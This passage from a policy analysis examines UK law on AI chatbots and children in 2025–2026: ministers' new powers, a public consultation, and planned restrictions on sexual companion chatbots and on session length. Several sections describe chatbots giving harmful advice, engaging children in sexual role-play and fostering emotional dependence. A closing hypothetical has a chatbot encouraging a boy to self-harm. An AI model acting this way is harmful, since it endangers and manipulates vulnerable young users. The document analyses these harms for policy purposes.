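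The Act contains other AI offences, which may have added to the confusion. Osborne Clarke describes new crimes of making or supplying tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. These offences apply to both companies and individuals, but they concern tools made or adapted for those purposes, so they are not a general offence of supplying an unsafe chatbot.

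### How far ministers can rewrite the Act

Kidron also objected to "one person in one department having absolute power" over a law that Parliament had debated for years. The Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament, had made the constitutional case in more detail nine days earlier. Its paper, *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (England and Fox, 2026), pointed out that ministers could amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new one.

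The long list of things regulations may do sets few limits on the power, because under the section the power only "includes" them. England and Fox thought ministers could also create new crimes or give themselves more powers. They cited Jonathan Hall KC, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who noted that such crimes could apply to users, such as those who possess an AI tool designed to make illegal content. Any future government will have the same power. MPs had little chance to examine it, because ministers introduced it after the bill had finished its main stages in the Commons.

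In its memorandum, the government answers that the power is "appropriately constrained and predictable", since ministers can use it only against illegal AI content and AI-assisted crime. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, similarly told Yan that the changes "aren't necessarily a blank cheque". The final text partly supports them, because it forbids ministers to amend the section of the Online Safety Act that defines harm, so they cannot widen the power by redefining the harm it is meant to reduce.

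The memorandum is less convincing on why Parliament could not write the duties into the bill. It says that chatbots work differently from social networks and need tailored rules, and the evidence for those rules was not yet available. That is a good reason to leave the details to regulations, but ministers had already announced the principle that every chatbot provider must meet the illegal content duties. They could have put that principle in the Act and delegated the rest. England and Fox note that the government's own guidance discourages taking powers because there has been too little time to develop a policy. They also doubt that regulations save much time, since Parliament can pass a short bill within weeks.

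Regulations are also easier to challenge in court. Judges can strike down regulations that exceed the power they were made under or breach human rights, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. A chatbot company facing an Ofcom fine could therefore argue that the duty itself was unlawful, which it could not do if the duty were in the Act.

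## Harm to children and the restrictions promised

A chatbot can harm a child without producing anything illegal, but the power over AI services that ministers gained in April 2026 covers only crime. For harms that are not illegal, the government relied on a public consultation and a second Act. Before the consultation and that Act, Narayan's department had answered MPs' questions about harmful advice, sexual role-play and companion chatbots. Its answers were mostly accurate, but they described duties that a model-only chatbot does not have.

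### Harmful advice

On 13 October 2025 the department answered an MP who had asked for an assessment of how well online safety rules protected people from harmful advice by chatbots. Its reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, described the rules but did not assess them. The department said regulated services with chatbots must protect all users from illegal content and children from age-inappropriate content, and that this covers advice that is illegal or "meets the definition of harmful content to children".

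The description is correct, and some bad advice, such as encouragement to suicide or a starvation plan, clearly meets one of the two tests. The Online Safety Act also has a less serious category that includes content encouraging people to take a harmful substance, or a harmful amount of an ordinary one.

Other bad advice is probably neither. A chatbot might persuade a depressed teenager not to tell her parents, or wrongly assure her that she doesn't need a doctor. Respondents to the government's later consultation worried about this sort of advice, but the Act has no category for it.

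### Sexual role-play

On 21 October, the department answered a question about statutory safeguards against using chatbots to simulate both sexual activity and sexual scenarios involving children. Its reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Pornography* (2025), dealt almost entirely with child sexual abuse. The department cited a planned offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate abuse material, and said regulated services must remove illegal content and keep harmful content from children.

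It did not say whether the government planned any safeguard against sexual role-play in general. The planned offence would not have provided one, because ordinary companion chatbots aren't designed to generate abuse material.

Sexual images of children are illegal content, but the legal position of other sexual material depends heavily on the medium. Ofcom applies the age-check rule to pornographic audio, images and video, but the rule excludes text, so a companion chatbot may need to check users' ages if it speaks pornographic content aloud but not if it types the same words. Section 61 of the Online Safety Act also leaves text-only pornography out of the most serious category of content harmful to children.

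Written role-play between a chatbot and a child is therefore usually neither illegal content nor a kind of harmful content that the Act names. An adult who sent a child the same messages for sexual gratification would commit an offence, but only a person can commit that offence. The Act also has a residual category for unnamed kinds of content that pose a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Ofcom could argue that explicit role-play belongs in that category, but only for a chatbot that the Act already covers.

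### Companion chatbots and dependence

In January 2026 an MP asked what the department had discussed with Ofcom about regulating chatbots and "companions" that expose children to harmful content. The answer of 23 January, on Parallel Parliament, mentioned regular discussions with Ofcom on online safety but did not mention companions.

A companion chatbot, like any other, can produce illegal content or content harmful to children. But users can also become emotionally dependent on it through thousands of friendly messages, none of which falls into either category. The closest the Act comes to addressing this is a requirement that user-to-user services, when assessing risks to children, consider features that affect how much children use the service. The example it gives is a feature that plays content automatically, which is quite different from a chatbot character telling users it misses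 them.

Kendall told MPs in December 2025 that she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI tools, according to CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025). In her written statement of 2 March 2026, published by UK Parliament, she mentioned growing concern about children treating chatbots "as if they were real people".

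Narayan said much less about dependence. In *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*, an interview for *The House* magazine, Crowther reported that in October 2025 Narayan had just started a TikTok account where he took questions such as "Should you be friends with AI?" The article doesn't give his answer, and nothing else in it concerns dependence.

On 8 June 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Caroline Voaden asked Narayan in the Commons whether addictiveness would count when ministers set age restrictions for sites, platforms, games and features. He called addiction "an important vector of harm" that was very much on ministers' minds (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is the closest he came to addressing chatbot addiction, but the exchange was about social media and games. When another MP raised Grok and other chatbots that day, he spoke about the consultation and the pace of government action.

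Ten days later, the parenting site Mumsnet published an interview with Narayan. In *Minister insists under-16 social media ban "is going to happen"*, Evans (2026) reports that he discussed infinite scroll and contact from strangers. She does not mention chatbots, although the government had announced restrictions on them that same week. Narayan's only recorded comment on the harm that Kendall singled out is therefore a general remark about addiction.

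### The consultation and the second power

The government opened a consultation on 2 March 2026, according to a letter sent that day in Narayan's name to the chair of the Commons Education Committee. The letter, *Government launches a landmark and world-leading consultation* (Narayan, 2026), described the subject as the childhood children "deserve in an online world". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued the consultation document, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). In a written answer of 27 April, available on Parallel Parliament, the department said it was seeking views on harms linked to chatbots as well as social media, and on ways to reduce them.

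The consultation closed on 26 May. The government heard from 116,211 people, including more than 54,000 parents and 14,000 children, through open questionnaires and representative polls. DSIT published the results in June in *Growing up in the online world: progress statement* (2026). In the parents' questionnaire, 95% wanted restrictions on what chatbots can do, as did 74% of the 16 to 21-year-olds who responded. People who fill in a government questionnaire about online harm are likely to be more worried than most, so these figures are better evidence of what concerned respondents wanted than of how common the harm is.

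Ministers could act on the results through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law at the end of April, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* notes. Section 70 adds another delegated power to the Online Safety Act. CMS's *The UK social media ban for children* quotes the power's purpose as "protecting … children from a risk of harm" and explains that regulations can require providers to prevent or restrict access.

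That purpose extends beyond crime, so the power can cover legal content and product design. Kendall told MPs on 1 July that it would let ministers "address features and functions", according to Westminster Brief. However, controlling access is a blunt way to deal with bad advice. Ministers can keep a child away from a chatbot or one of its features, but it is less clear that they could use the power to make the chatbot answer a distressed child well.

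### The measures of June and July 2026

The government announced its plans on 15 June, two of which concern chatbots. Under-18s would have no access to chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Children could still use general-purpose chatbots, but users would have to prove they were over 18 to reach features that enable sexually explicit interaction. A letter of 26 June in Narayan's name describes the same two measures.

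DSIT cited research by campaign groups and charities that found grooming-like behaviour on both romantic companion apps and general services. The children's charity NSPCC submitted an account, based on a Childline contact, of a 13-year-old girl who had seen more explicit things online but said that "roleplaying about it feels more real".

More than eight in ten parents who answered the full consultation put simulated romantic relationships among the riskiest things chatbots do, but neither planned measure would cover a chatbot that plays a devoted boyfriend and never becomes sexual.

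Kendall again described a plan as if it were law. Westminster Brief's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* reports that she told the Commons on 15 June that Britain had "today" become the first country to ban chatbots that offer sexualised content to under-18s. On 1 July she said "we have banned" sexualised companion chatbots. Ministers had announced a ban but still had to write the regulations.

In mid-July, days before Narayan changed jobs, the department promised further restrictions in *Growing up in the online world: government response* (2026). Chatbots will have to impose regular breaks on under-18s, whose length and frequency will follow expert advice. Ministers will also "consider all options" on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, including barring children from some of them. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt.

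The government intends the breaks to address dependence. In the full consultation, 80% of respondents thought chatbots that mimic friendship carried particular risks, as did 68% of the 16 to 21-year-olds. Breaks may well shorten sessions, but a child who thinks of a chatbot as her closest friend can return afterwards, and the provider can choose how the character greets her. The department had tested curfews and time limits on social media with about 300 teenagers, but it cited no trial of breaks on chatbots.

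The chapter on chatbots also did not explain how a provider would know who is under 18. If general-purpose chatbots have no age gate, a provider could interrupt every user, trust the age that users give, or estimate it from how they write.

In the July document, the department also gives its plainest statement of how far the Online Safety Act extends. It says that "the majority of chatbots most used by children" are already covered and that some are not. It gives no count, seven months after MPs had twice asked for one. The department promises that every chatbot will have to act on illegal content, but makes no such promise about content harmful to children.

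### How much further to go

Child protection groups wanted more. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images, included the regulation of chatbots and companion services among the new laws it sought in *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA*, published in May 2026. The Mental Health Foundation told the consultation that commercial chatbots, unlike therapy, "can be designed to foster dependency".

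If dependence comes from design, rules about sexual content and session length leave much of the cause unaddressed. Providers decide whether a character says it is lonely, remembers a child's secrets or objects when she tries to leave. Baroness Kidron's defeated amendments would have dealt with some of these features by limiting emotional intimacy. Regulations could still target such features individually, without keeping children off chatbots altogether.

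One argument against age restrictions is that children would lose useful help. A 15-year-old with dyslexia told the National Youth Agency that without a chatbot she would struggle and "knock myself down". Another pupil used one when a maths teacher's explanation hadn't worked. Gemma Erskine, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK social media restrictions for under-18s confirmed*, wants more research first and wants children to keep general-purpose tools, even though these sometimes produce unsuitable content.

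*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper on US state bills from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, goes further. It argues that legislators are copying ineffective measures from social media, namely age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. It recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms instead. Age checks also burden adults, because a service can't identify children without checking other people too.

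These are good arguments against barring children from all chatbots, which the government has not proposed, but they are weak against an adults-only rule for sexual companions, because it would not take away help with schoolwork. Chatbots that act as friends are a harder case. The department called the evidence on children's development and critical thinking "currently inconclusive", and said children valued a place to discuss their feelings without judgement. That favours rules on particular manipulative features over an age limit, at least until the research is better.

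### Progress by December 2026

Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary now responsible for online safety, made her main statement on 8 September, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). She promised a law requiring protections against nude images on children's phones and tablets, and a requirement that apps used by children stop them from seeing or sharing nudity. She announced nothing specifically about chatbots, but the app requirement could affect those that make images, depending on how ministers draft it.

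DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated on 18 September, gives her department's timetable. Ministers would lay the first regulations before Parliament by the end of the year, and the changes should take effect in spring 2027. Kendall had said in the July response that the first set would cover social media for under-16s and that further regulations would follow within a year. The sexual chatbot restrictions and the breaks may therefore not reach Parliament until the summer of 2027. Figueiredo (2026), in *Latest UK social media safety package leaves plenty of questions unanswered*, pointed out in July that it was still unclear which services the measures would cover and how they would fit with Ofcom's existing rules.

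The government has given no comparable date for using the Crime and Policing Act power. In July it said only that it would "act swiftly". No chatbot regulations under either Act appear to have been in force by early December 2026.

Ofcom will have to enforce whatever rules ministers make. In *June progress statement*, a letter of 15 June, Kendall (2026) asked it to report by October on reliable ways to tell whether someone is over 16. That age check matters most for the social media ban, because the chatbot restrictions apply up to 18. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, wrote the next day that the regulator was ready to implement the ban and the limits on dangerous features.

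IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that in November Ofcom proposed tougher rules on child sexual abuse material, including material made with AI. Until ministers use their new power, such rules can apply only to services that the Online Safety Act already covers. A week after the proposal, Ofcom published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), which found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups turn to chatbots for companionship.

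Since becoming AI minister, Narayan appears to have made no notable public statement about children and chatbots.

### A 15-year-old and a companion chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old boy spends his evenings with a companion chatbot that answers from its model alone. It encourages him to hurt himself, offers sexual role-play and gives him dangerous diet advice, and he now confides only in it. The table sets out the provider's duties under the Online Safety Act, including those that new regulations would add.

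| What the chatbot does | Law in 2025 | Under the promised measures | In force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages self-harm | No duty | Illegal content duties, if the reply amounts to a crime | No new duty |
| Offers sexual role-play | Age checks for explicit images, video or audio; no duty for text | No access for under-18s if sex is the main purpose; otherwise, proof of age for sexual features | Same as in 2025 |
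| Gives dangerous diet advice | No duty | Nothing definite | No new duty |
| Fosters dependence | No duty | Regular breaks | No new duty |

On self-harm, much depends on whether the regulations specify whose intention counts. If they don't, the provider could argue that it intended no harm and that none of the replies is illegal. If the boy had been reading material that a chatbot found by searching the web, the children's duties could have protected him without proof of intent.

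The promised restrictions are least likely to cover the diet advice. If it amounts to instructions for an eating disorder, the promised action on harmful mental health advice might eventually cover it, and ministers could bar children from the service. If it is only a reckless crash diet, it may fall outside all of the government's plans.

The outcome for the boy also depends on what the provider says its product is for. If it exists mainly for sex, he should lose access, which would end the other harms. If it is sold as a friend and sexual role-play is an extra, he keeps access. The provider would have to block the role-play and interrupt him at intervals, but the character could still tell him that nobody else understands him.
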